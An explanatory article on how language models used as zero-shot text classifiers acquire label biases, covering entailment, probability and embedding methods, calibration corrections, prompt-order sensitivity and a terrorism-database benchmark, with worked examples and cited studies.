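# Bias in language models used as zero-shot text classifiers, and how it is detected

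## How a language model sorts text into categories it was not trained on

In zero-shot text classification, a computer system sorts text into categories it knows only by a name or short description, without first being shown labelled examples. A user supplies a sentence and a list of categories such as "sports, politics, religion", and the system picks one using associations it learned from general text. Most such systems today are language models, which learn to predict words from very large collections of writing. Researchers use them to label news articles and social media posts, moderation teams use them to look for abuse, and in 2025 US officials used ChatGPT to help cancel humanities grants.

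The associations that let a model classify text this way can also skew its classifications. The model may favor one label even without evidence from the text, or treat a word typical of a category as proof that the text belongs there. It may also miss text that belongs to a category but contains none of the usual words.

In *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) defined "zero-shot" strictly, to mean that the classifier has seen no labelled data for any of the labels it has to assign. Much earlier work had trained a classifier on some of a task's labels and tested it on all of them. Yin and colleagues also pointed out that an ordinary classifier converts its labels into index numbers, so it doesn't use the meaning of a label such as "sports". In zero-shot classification, the label's wording is almost the only information the system has about the category.

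The attraction is mostly practical. There is no training set to build, and a new category costs one new sentence in the prompt, the instruction that goes to the model. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 current language models on 18 labelling tasks and paid between about 4 cents and $7.90 per thousand texts. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, estimated that coding 100,000 tweets on four questions with a mid-priced model costs about $337, or under $50 if each request carries 25 tweets and all four questions. (Their prompts included a few worked examples, so theirs was not strictly a zero-shot test.)

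Accuracy is a weaker reason to use zero-shot classification. In Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison, the best 2026 model for each task beat GPT-4's 2023 score on 16 of the 18 tasks. But RoBERTa-large, an older and far smaller model trained on labelled examples, did better on 9 of the 17 tasks where a comparison was possible. Similarly, Meher (2026) writes in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a guide for political scientists, that prompting an off-the-shelf model takes the least expertise but does not guarantee that the model's internal representations suit the subject.

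### Four routes from text to label

Yin and colleagues used textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one passage supports another. The text serves as the premise. Each label fills a template to make a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports" or "the people there need shelter". A model that has learned entailment from unrelated sentence pairs scores the text against each hypothesis, and the decision rule is:

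*Choose the label whose hypothesis has the highest entailment score.*

When several labels can apply at once, the rule accepts every label the model classifies as entailed, or "none" if there are no such labels. Some entailment models score each pair for entailment (e), neutrality (n) and contradiction (c). *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark of 38 zero-shot classifiers, reduces these scores to one number, e − log(exp(n) + exp(c)), which is the log-odds of entailment against the other two outcomes together.

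Yin and colleagues tested their combined entailment models on questions from the Yahoo Answers website, spread evenly over ten topics. The combined models were right 45.7% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the same topic. Accuracy depended heavily on how the labels were worded. When one of the models received a dictionary definition of each topic instead of its name, its accuracy fell from 44.9% to 14.5%. The definition of "sports" was roughly "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition", which is accurate but is not how people usually write about sports.

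Another route compares the probabilities of label words. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. So a user can write a prompt such as "what is the sentiment of the following review?", add the review, and look up the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the answer. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, give the rule in this form:

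*P(label k | text) = P(word k | prompt with text) ÷ the sum of P(word j | prompt with text) over all label words j; choose the label with the highest value.*

If "good" has a probability of 0.03 and "bad" has 0.01, the review counts as positive with a probability of 0.75, even though 96% of the model's probability went to other words. The classification depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which can partly reflect the label prior, the probability a label has before any evidence from the text. For chat-style models, Aarab uses a variant in which the prompt lists the labels as options A, B, C and so on, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters.

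Embeddings turn the problem into geometry. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The program converts the text and each label description separately, then measures the angle between them:

*Choose the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector of the text.*

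Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A user can also write several phrasings of each label and average the similarities. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) analyses this version for images and captions. A similar method uses a reranker, a type of model used in search engines. It processes the text and one label description together, as if they were a query and a document, and scores how well they match.

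Finally, one can simply ask. The prompt contains the text, the list of labels, perhaps a definition of each, and a request to choose. The model generates an answer, and a short program extracts a label from it:

*The label is whichever permitted option the program finds in the answer.*

This method is the easiest to set up and the hardest to inspect. Ibrahim and Zaki note that a failed extraction produces a wrong label without an error message. None of the 19 commercial interfaces they used returned usable word probabilities, so they had to ask each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Without these probabilities, a user cannot see how close the other labels came or reweight the scores to correct for a label prior. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that seemingly minor differences in prompts, settings and even computing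 environments can change the labels.

Aarab's benchmark gives a rough comparison of these methods across 22 English datasets. It scores each classifier by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed texts and wrongly included ones, and weights every category equally. The best entailment model averaged 0.60 and the best embedding model 0.62. The best chat-style model, choosing among lettered options, averaged 0.67, and the best reranker 0.72. Aarab tested no model above about 12 billion parameters, so the results exclude the largest commercial systems. Scores varied much more between tasks than between methods. The best reranker scored 0.92 on sentiment but 0.49 on emotion. Part of that gap must come from the number of categories, since most of the sentiment datasets have two and one of the emotion datasets has 32. People also tend to say directly that a film was bad, but are less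 likely to say that they feel ashamed.

### How a word becomes a marker

All four routes depend on associations between the words of a text and the words of a label. A marker is a word or feature that a model treats as evidence for a category. Counting is the simplest way to see how a word becomes a marker.

In an invented collection of 1,000,000 documents, 20,000 concern religion. The word "church" appears in 10,000 documents. If the word were unrelated to religion, 2% of those documents, or 200, would concern religion by chance. The actual number is 4,000, which is 20 times as many. The word "lamp" also appears in 10,000 documents, and 300 of them concern religion, 1.5 times the number expected by chance.

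Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, puts such ratios on a logarithmic scale:

*PMI(word, category) = log₂ [ P(word and category) ÷ (P(word) × P(category)) ]*

For "church" this is log₂(0.004 ÷ (0.01 × 0.02)) = log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. For "lamp" it is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.6 bits. A value of zero means that the word and the category occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. The measure goes back to the information theorist Robert Fano in 1961. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed using it to measure word association across a large part of the language without questioning people.

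Suppose a text describes someone who lights a lamp in front of family photographs each evening. A reader who grew up with that custom may recognise it at once as a household devotion, but the individual words are weak evidence that the text is about religion. "Lamp" raises the chance that a document concerns religion from 2% to 3%, whereas "church" would raise it to 40%, and there is no reason to think "evening" or "photographs" would help much. The combination could be much stronger evidence than any one of the words, but only in a collection with enough texts that describe the practice and connect it with religion.

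Language models don't keep a table like this, and PMI illustrates the pressure that training puts on a model, not how the model computes. There is decent evidence that this pressure exists. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as that between a country and its currency. The number of times two things appeared together in the training text correlated at 0.82 with how close to linear the model's internal encoding of the relation was, a stronger correlation than for the frequency of either thing alone. The connection to PMI is more direct for embeddings. Mehta and Harchaoui prove, for images and captions, that the similarity score of suitable encoders approximates how often the two occur together divided by how often they would by chance, which is the ratio inside the PMI formula.

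However, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that co-occurrence explained models' progress early in training but not later. Models built on the transformer, the design behind current chat systems, came to rely on richer features, so a capable model may well recognise the lamp text. Co-occurrence counts explain why that text is harder than one about a church, but they can't show whether a given model will fail on it.

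### Explicit and implicit expression

An explicit expression shows its category through conventional words, such as a slur, "church" or "I was frightened". An implicit expression belongs to its category without using such words, through irony, stereotype, allusion or plain description. Yin and colleagues give an example from their emotion data, "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", which has the human label fear. The sentence doesn't mention fear, but a reader infers it by imagining what might have happened to the brother.

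Yin and colleagues found that methods that only match words did badly on emotion. Even with entailment, their models recognised the needs "water", "food" and "shelter" in disaster reports much better than "evacuation", "infrastructure" or "regime change". They attribute this partly to the labels, since the first three are everyday words that appear in the texts. Those three were also more frequent in the data, which may explain some of the difference.

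Current models still vary widely in how well they classify this kind of material. On a task about implicit hate, where random guessing would score 16.7 out of 100 on macro F1, the 19 language models in Ibrahim and Zaki's study scored from 17.8 (Mistral Medium) to 59.7 (Claude Opus 5). The older model, which was trained on labelled examples, had scored 62.5. A newspaper or ministry that says it "used AI" to find hateful posts therefore tells the public little about how accurate its results are.

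Whether a sign is explicit or implicit depends on who is reading. In a community where everyone lights the lamp, the lamp is as conventional a sign of devotion as a church is elsewhere. It is implicit only by the conventions that dominate the training text, or by those of the people who wrote the category description.

### Counting the errors

Suppose someone builds the crudest possible classifier for the invented collection and labels a document religious whenever it contains the word "church". The counts are:

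| | Concerns religion | Does not concern religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "church": classified as religious | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| No "church": classified as not religious | 16,000 | 974,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the category that the classifier puts in it, here 6,000 of 980,000, or 0.6%. The false negative rate is the share of texts in the category that the classifier misses, here 16,000 of 20,000, or 80%. Technical papers more often use the term recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, or 20% here.

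Despite these figures, summary statistics can make the classifier look good. It labels 97.8% of all documents correctly, but a program that never answered "religious" would label 98% correctly. The false positive rate is tiny, yet six out of ten documents the classifier flags as religious are not, because there are so many non-religious documents in which "church" can appear as a street name or a surname.

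An overall rate can also hide a group that the classifier misses completely. If none of the 300 religious documents with a lamp in them mentions a church, the false negative rate for those documents is 100%. If an improved classifier caught all 300, the overall rate would fall only from 80% to 78.5%. Anyone looking for bias has to calculate the rates separately for each kind of text or each community.

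Most classifiers produce a score, and the user sets a threshold above which a text enters the category. Lowering the threshold includes more of the texts that belong, but also more that do not. Whether it is worse to miss a text or to include one wrongly depends on the use. A historian searching an archive can discard false positives by hand, while a grant applicant may never learn that a classifier flagged the application. In practice, nobody has full counts of the correct and incorrect classifications, so an auditor has to estimate them by having people label a sample.

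Errors that consistently lean in one direction do more harm to a study than random errors, which add noise. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) warns that even small systematic biases can compound when researchers use a model's labels in regressions or hypothesis tests.

### Statistical bias and cultural bias

Statistical bias is systematic error that comes from frequencies, label wording or thresholds. One example is the drop from 44.9% to 14.5% when definitions replaced topic names. People agree on which Yahoo questions were about sports, so the drop reflects the model's weaker performance with one wording than with the other. An engineer with a set of agreed answers can measure this kind of bias and often reduce it by rewording the label or changing the threshold.

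Cultural bias arises when a system treats the associations and judgements of some communities as if they held for everyone. The reference labels used to score a classifier can carry this bias, because they are human judgements about which answers are correct. Suppose the annotators who decided which of the invented documents "concern religion" thought of religion as congregations, clergy and scripture, and passed over another 700 lamp documents that describe household devotions. With those included, 1,000 of the 10,000 lamp documents are religious, and the total number of religious documents rises to 20,700. The ratio to chance rises from 1.5 to 4.8 and the PMI from 0.6 to 2.3 bits, so "lamp" was a weak marker of religion partly because of who labelled the documents.

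That example also shows how the two kinds overlap. The low count for "lamp" looks statistical because it is a matter of frequency, but the frequencies reflect whose practices get written about and under what name. People who light the lamp every evening have little reason to use the word "religion" when they mention it. A lower threshold would include some of these texts, but it would also admit many documents about furniture. It would not change the annotators' idea of religion, so an audit that used their reference labels would still score the correct answer as an error.

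As a rough test, if informed people from the communities concerned would agree on the right label, the remaining error is mostly statistical; otherwise, improving the score means choosing a side. Disagreement is common even among trained coders who share a codebook. The two human coders who labeled the tweets that Pipal and colleagues reused differed on 6% to 21% of the items, depending on the question. Ibrahim and Zaki similarly caution that they measured their results against a single settled label for each text, although trained annotators disagree about the underlying concepts.

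After training a chat model on general text, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare possible answers, and developers adjust the model toward the ones those people rated higher. The raters' sense of what is offensive, or of when it is rude to accuse someone of prejudice, can then also affect the labels. This makes a wrong label harder to diagnose, because faults that need different fixes can produce the same label. A chat model that fails to label a sarcastic post as hateful may not have learned to associate that kind of sarcasm with hatred, or it may have learned the association but also learned from the ratings to read such posts charitably.

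## Label words the model prefers before it reads the text

A language model asked whether a blank post is "hateful" or "neutral" will often give one label a clearly higher probability. This label prior also affects how the model classifies real posts, especially those with weak evidence either way. Researchers can estimate the prior without labelled examples and, if they have access to the model's probabilities, partly correct for it.

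### The content-free test

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested this on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt contained one negative and one positive film review, both correctly labelled, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

Examples in the prompt can cause part of this preference, since GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label appeared most often among the examples or closest to the end. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so it avoids both effects, but GPT-3 also favored label words that are common in general text. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 sort entries from DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset, into 14 types without examples. The types were equally frequent, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the labels, a word's frequency in Google's Ngram counts correlated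 at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it. That is a fairly strong relationship for such a crude measure, though it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

A label can also lose probability to its own synonyms. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but much of a language model's probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when the other option was written "U.S. of A." In a hate speech task, "racist" and "abusive" could take probability away from "hateful".

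### Dividing by the prior

The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which separates the evidence in the text from the probability a label had beforehand:

*P(label k | text) = P(text | label k) × P(label k) ÷ P(text)*

If a model's scores behave roughly like the left-hand side, dividing each score by the label's prior leaves P(text | label k) ÷ P(text). Since P(text) is the same for every label, rescaling the results to add up to one removes it:

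*corrected score of label k = (score k ÷ prior k) ÷ the sum of (score j ÷ prior j) over all labels j*

Suppose a model scores a post 0.6 for "hateful" and 0.4 for "neutral", and scores a blank input 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the post's scores by the blank input's gives 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 and 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, which add up to 2.75. The corrected scores are 0.75 ÷ 2.75, or about 0.27, for "hateful" and 0.73 for "neutral". The label changes from "hateful" to "neutral" because the model gave "hateful" a lower probability for the post than for the blank input.

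With two labels, this moves the threshold. The post now counts as hateful only if its raw score exceeds the prior of 0.8, instead of 0.5. With one sentiment prompt tested by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

They call their procedure contextual calibration, by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale. (In statistics, "calibration" more often means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.) When the prompt contained no examples, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, a set of news stories on four topics, and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBpedia. It did not change accuracy on a textual entailment task. The gain also depended on the choice of blank. In a separate comparison on AG News, accuracy rose from 48.5% without correction to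 57.3% with "abc" as the blank and 66.5% with the average of three blanks.

Holtzman and colleagues use almost the same division. They divide an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short stub typical of the task, such as "because". The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI described earlier, here between a question and an answer. Their method was the best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the size of the model, but it was not dependable on any single task. On sorting questions into six types, it raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy from 30.2% to 61.6% but lowered the next larger model's from 34.0% to 32.4%.

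To test whether competition between synonyms was the cause, the researchers reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions. They compared how probable each reason made "the bar closed", rather than how probable each reason was after "the bar closed because". The scored words are then the same for both options, so synonyms can't compete. If competition had been making the raw scores less accurate, accuracy should have risen. It rose at four of the eight model sizes, stayed level at one and fell at three, including the largest. The division clearly helps, but this result is weak evidence that it does so by correcting for competition between synonyms. The reversed questions may read less naturally, which could hide a gain.

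### Choosing the blank

The placeholder "N/A" is not always neutral. Fei, Hou and colleagues found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) that using it to correct for label bias made GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lean further toward "positive" on sentiment tasks. Correcting with random English words did not have this effect.

A general-purpose blank input also fails to measure how the subject matter affects the model's preference. Given random English words, GPT-J showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral". Given random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate speech detection, it had a prior of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", although the collection had nearly equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets. Fei and colleagues compare this to medicine, where the ordinary vocabulary of patient descriptions is associated with being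 sick, so a model will tend to answer "sick" even for healthy patients.

Another correction builds the blank input from the unlabelled texts. It pools their words, draws as many at random as an average text contains, and records the probability the model gives each label for those words. It repeats this 20 times and uses the average probabilities as the prior. Fifty unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate. On three Twitter tasks (hate, irony and offensive language), GPT-J without examples averaged a macro F1 of 56.0 out of 100 from raw probabilities. Using "N/A" as the blank input lowered this to 30.9, while using random words from the texts raised it to 65.9. GPT-3 showed the same pattern.

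Random words from hateful tweets still contain some evidence of hate. Slurs in the vocabulary raise the measured prior for "hate", so dividing by that prior lowers the "hate" score of every post. This is appropriate for a collection in which half the posts are hateful, but if nearly all of them were, it would change many correct "hate" labels to "neutral".

Another option is to use label words with fewer associations. Fei and colleagues tried "favor" and "against", and also "X" and "Y", with eight labelled examples in the prompt to show what the labels meant. These labels removed the skew caused by the tweets' vocabulary and improved the uncorrected scores. But "hate" and "neutral" did best after the correction, presumably because their meanings help the model as well as bias it.

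Liusie and colleagues correct for the model's preferences using the unlabelled texts themselves instead of an empty text. Each label has a weight that multiplies its score. A program runs the classifier on all the texts and adjusts the weights until each label's average probability matches its assumed share of the collection, by default an equal share. Liusie and colleagues tested this on film reviews with FlanT5, a Google model, using six prompts and 25 pairs of label words. Raw accuracy averaged 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points between settings. Dividing by the prior from an empty text raised the average to 89.1%. Adjusting the weights to give equal shares raised it to 90.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Weights tuned on the correct answers reached 91.2%, so better weights could have added almost nothing.

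Another approach is to change the model instead of its scores. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, used GPT-4 to write phrases without content, such as "A message without purpose." They then adjusted about 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters to bring the label probabilities for those phrases closer together. In zero-shot tests, this scored about the same as correcting the output on AG News (54.5 against 54.3), but higher on a Twitter task (51.7 against 43.4). The adjustment has to stop early, because one batch of 32 phrases helped consistently, but after many more the model began to lose its ability to tell texts apart.

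### Labels with several tokens

The division is simplest when each label is a single token. Tokens are the units in which language models process text, usually common words or pieces of longer ones. "Sports" is typically one token, while "Business & Finance" is several, and the probability of a longer label is a product:

*P(label) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | all earlier tokens)*

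A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so long labels start at a disadvantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, greatly overused the labels "Health" and "Sports" on the Yahoo topics. The usual remedy is to take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean per token. But this favors labels with predictable tokens. "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises that label's average whatever the text is about.

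Their own method normalises for length and then divides by the prior, using the average of five blanks:

*corrected score = P(label | text)^(1/n) ÷ P(label | blank)^(1/n)*

Several scoring methods were compared on eight datasets, with no examples in the prompt. The table gives macro F1 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | AG News (4 labels) | DBpedia (14 labels) | Bank customer queries (77 labels) | Average of all 8 datasets |
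|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 58.5 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 30.6 |
| Length normalisation only | 17.7 | 57.6 | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| Older correction (division only) | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Length normalisation and division | 57.8 | 67.4 | 41.5 | 46.7 |
| Free answer, matched to the nearest label | 56.2 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 40.4 |

The older correction did far worse than no correction. Its scores on AG News and DBpedia are what a classifier would get by giving every text the same label. The original version by Zhao and colleagues avoids this by using only the first token of each label, but it can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", which start with the same token.

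An invented example shows how the collapse happens. The one-token label "Health" has a probability of 0.6 after a text about health and 0.2 after "N/A", so its ratio is 3. A six-token label on another subject is very improbable in both cases. But if each of its tokens is twice as probable after the text as after "N/A", because any topic label is a more natural continuation of a real text, its ratio is 2⁶, or 64. The ratio for "Health" can't exceed 5 for any text, because its prior is 0.2. Taking the sixth root of the longer label's ratio reduces it from 64 to 2, which is below the 3 for "Health", so the text is classified correctly.

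Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show the same effect by adding the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth sentiment label. For a delighted product review, Llama assigned this label a raw probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. The older correction raised it to 0.99, while the new one gave 0.81 to the correct label, "very positive".

Normalising for length seems to matter more than the choice of blank. In a test with five examples in the prompt, the researchers tried four corrections, including the one with random words from the texts. The averages ranged from 15.4 to 22.2 without length normalisation and from 62.1 to 65.9 with it. The problem persisted in a larger model. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 32.0 from raw probabilities and 47.6 with the new method.

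The last row of the table shows a simpler method, in which the model writes any label and a second program finds the permitted label closest in meaning. This method scored lower on average than the new correction but beat it on four of the eight datasets, and it doesn't need any probabilities.

### What the correction cannot repair

Some of the skew in these experiments may come from the prompts. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, note that many studies use bare prompts that state neither the task nor the permitted labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also left out the list of labels, which probably explains part of the low raw score. Pecher and colleagues compared ten bare prompts with ten that gave instructions and listed the labels. On film reviews, the instructions raised the average accuracy of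 the basic Llama 3.1 from 69.2% to 85.4%, but on AG News they made the basic models perform worse. For the chat version with full instructions, correcting with an empty text added only about one point on AG News (70.4% to 71.5%) and almost nothing on multiple-choice questions. The large gains from 2021 therefore don't reliably predict how much a correction would help a current chat model with a complete prompt.

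Assuming that all categories are equally common works badly when one is rare. If 20 of 1,000 posts are hateful, forcing the average probability of "hateful" to one half will flag roughly 500 posts. At least 480 of those will be wrong, a false positive rate of about 49%. Liusie and colleagues' method accepts any shares, but the user has to know them, and the share of hateful posts is often what researchers are trying to measure.

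Dividing each label's score by its score on a blank input treats the categories as equally likely before any evidence, though it doesn't force them to receive equal shares of the predictions. With the priors from the earlier example, a post that scores 0.95 for "hateful" has a corrected score of 0.83. If only 5% of posts are hateful, multiplying the ratios by 0.05 for "hateful" and 0.95 for the other label before rescaling lowers the score to 0.20, so the standard correction would flag a post that is probably harmless.

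A correction that treats all texts alike also can't repair a wrong marker. Suppose a classifier scores a notice about roadworks on Church Street at 0.7 for "religious" and the text about the household lamp at 0.2. Any set of weights multiplies the odds of both texts by the same number, so the roadworks notice always scores higher. Multiplying by 5 raises the scores to 0.92 and 0.56, so both count as religious, while dividing by 5 lowers them to 0.32 and 0.05, so neither does. Fei and colleagues note a related difficulty with hate speech collections, which often include harmless posts that look hateful in order to test a classifier. Such posts may raise the measured prior for "hate", but lowering every post's score doesn't help the model tell them from hateful ones.

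### When the model returns only an answer

These corrections don't work with the many commercial chat services that don't return label probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that others return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is too few for a long list of labels. An auditor can still send blank inputs repeatedly and count the answers. With 200 requests and answers split evenly between two labels, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. But a chat model may reply that the text is missing, so an auditor learns more by changing the prompt around real texts and checking whether the labels change.

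The order of the labels can change a model's answer, although it shouldn't. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) explains that a language model encodes the position of each word in the prompt, so reordering the labels changes the input. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested ten models from seven providers on 200 film reviews. One prompt numbered the labels from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", and the other reversed the scale. After converting the numbers back into words, they found that between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the labels differed between the two prompts.

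Their prompts contained 25 labelled examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. In further experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, removing the examples made order-related changes 6.9 percentage points more common, even though accuracy improved. Contextual calibration increased the changes there by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that identical requests can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness. An auditor therefore needs to repeat the original prompt as a baseline. When Wang and colleagues did this at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its labels on an identical prompt and 10% when they reversed the order. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% and 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reversing the order had a significant effect beyond this baseline in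 six of the ten models.

Wording can be tested in the same way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 64 versions of each prompt, varying the label wording and five other components. It measured disagreement with Gini impurity, which for two labels is:

*Gini impurity = 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that give the first label*

The score is 0 if all 64 prompts produce the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the labels split evenly. A text labelled "hateful" with 48 prompts and "neutral" with 16 scores 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.375. Standardised label wording was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in agreement with human coders, roughly half the gain from explicit classification rules.

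Gini impurity measures how unstable the verdicts are but doesn't show which label they shift toward. Suppose reversing the order of the labels changes 100 verdicts in 1,000. If 50 change to "hateful" and 50 to "neutral", the share of hateful posts stays the same, and the main problem is unreliable labels for individual posts. If 90 change to "hateful" and 10 to "neutral", the share rises by 8 percentage points, and a study that used only one order would have reported that difference as a finding about the posts.

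The effect of rewording labels is harder to interpret than the effect of reordering them, because "abusive" and "hateful" are different categories and some posts should change label. The words themselves also strongly influence the classification. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions among the labels for protest reports. A small open model followed the new definitions in only 10.75% of cases and kept to the original labels in 55.8%.

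## Categories without distinctive words: conflict events and scanned documents

People often disagree about whether a post is hateful, so a wrong label may reflect a dispute about the category. They disagree less about whether a bomb went off or whether a page is an invoice. Neutral categories like these make it easier to see how much a classifier depends on conventional words, because a text without those words still has a fairly settled answer. Researchers can also test whether telling the model what the category means helps.

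### Words shared by the text and the label

The preference for matching words was already familiar from entailment models, which score whether a text supports a sentence such as "this text is about religion". *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) describes word overlap as a well-studied shortcut in these models and defines it as a ratio:

*word overlap = hypothesis words that also occur in the text ÷ all words in the hypothesis*

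Suppose the text is "The religion section of the bookshop is closed". Two of the five words in "this text is about religion" occur in it, so the overlap is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for "this text is about retail". A model that relied on overlap alone would classify a notice about a shop as religion. For "She lights a lamp in front of the family photographs", the overlap is zero with either label, so it can't be used to choose between them.

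Models can learn this shortcut from their training pairs, because a sentence that follows from a text often repeats its words. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) found that word overlap predicted the right answer much better in pairs built from similar sentences or translations than in pairs collected the usual way.

Ma and colleagues questioned in 2021 whether entailment models were robust enough for classification. *LIME* (2022) summarizes the problem as a heavy reliance on word patterns, which makes the classifiers' accuracy vary a lot between subject areas. It reduced the problem considerably with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled texts. *Forget NLI, Use a Dictionary* (2024) adopts another point from Ma and colleagues, that entailment concerns logical relations between sentences, while topic classification only requires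 judging whether a label is relevant.

Low overlap may also help explain why Yin and colleagues got worse results with dictionary definitions than with topic names.

Researchers still test entailment classifiers, for example in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026). But chat models are trained on far more varied text, so they need separate tests.

### Attack records

Meher used the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which covers more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2020. Each record has a short description and one or more of nine attack types. Nine models classified the same 2,000 incidents, all from 2017 or later.

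Three of the models were trained on labelled records from the database. ConfliBERT had first been trained on writing about armed conflict, while Confli-mBERT and ConflLlama started from general-purpose models. The other six were given only a prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 are commercial models, and Qwen 2.5 (14B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B) ran on an ordinary computer. Meher calls these six zero-shot, although the published prompt includes five worked examples.

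The scores below are F1 for each attack type. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of records given a label that really belong to it:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

| Attack type | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Three local models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing or explosion | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.48–0.80 |
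| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.31–0.67 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.37–0.56 |
| Attack on a facility | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.13 |
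| Barricade with hostages | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.03–0.11 |

Gemini 3 Flash matched the trained models on bombings, where words such as "detonated" identify the category, but scored 0.20 below ConfliBERT on assassinations. Descriptions of assassinations and armed assaults share phrases like "gunmen opened fire", so a classifier has to work out whether the attackers were targeting a particular person. The prompt may have made this harder, because one of its examples describes gunmen shooting civilians in a market and gives assassination a probability of 0.4.

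Bombings are also the most common type, and common categories tend to get higher F1 scores. But Gemini did better than any trained model on hijackings, the rarest type. Because the sample had only 8 hijackings, this is only weak evidence that having a distinctive word matters more than being common.

The largest gap is on "Unknown". About 11.5% of the incidents in the full test set have this label, so a program that answered "Unknown" every time would score about 0.21. All six prompted models scored lower. A score of 0.03 is roughly what a model would get if it found 4 of the roughly 230 "Unknown" incidents in the sample and made no false alarms.

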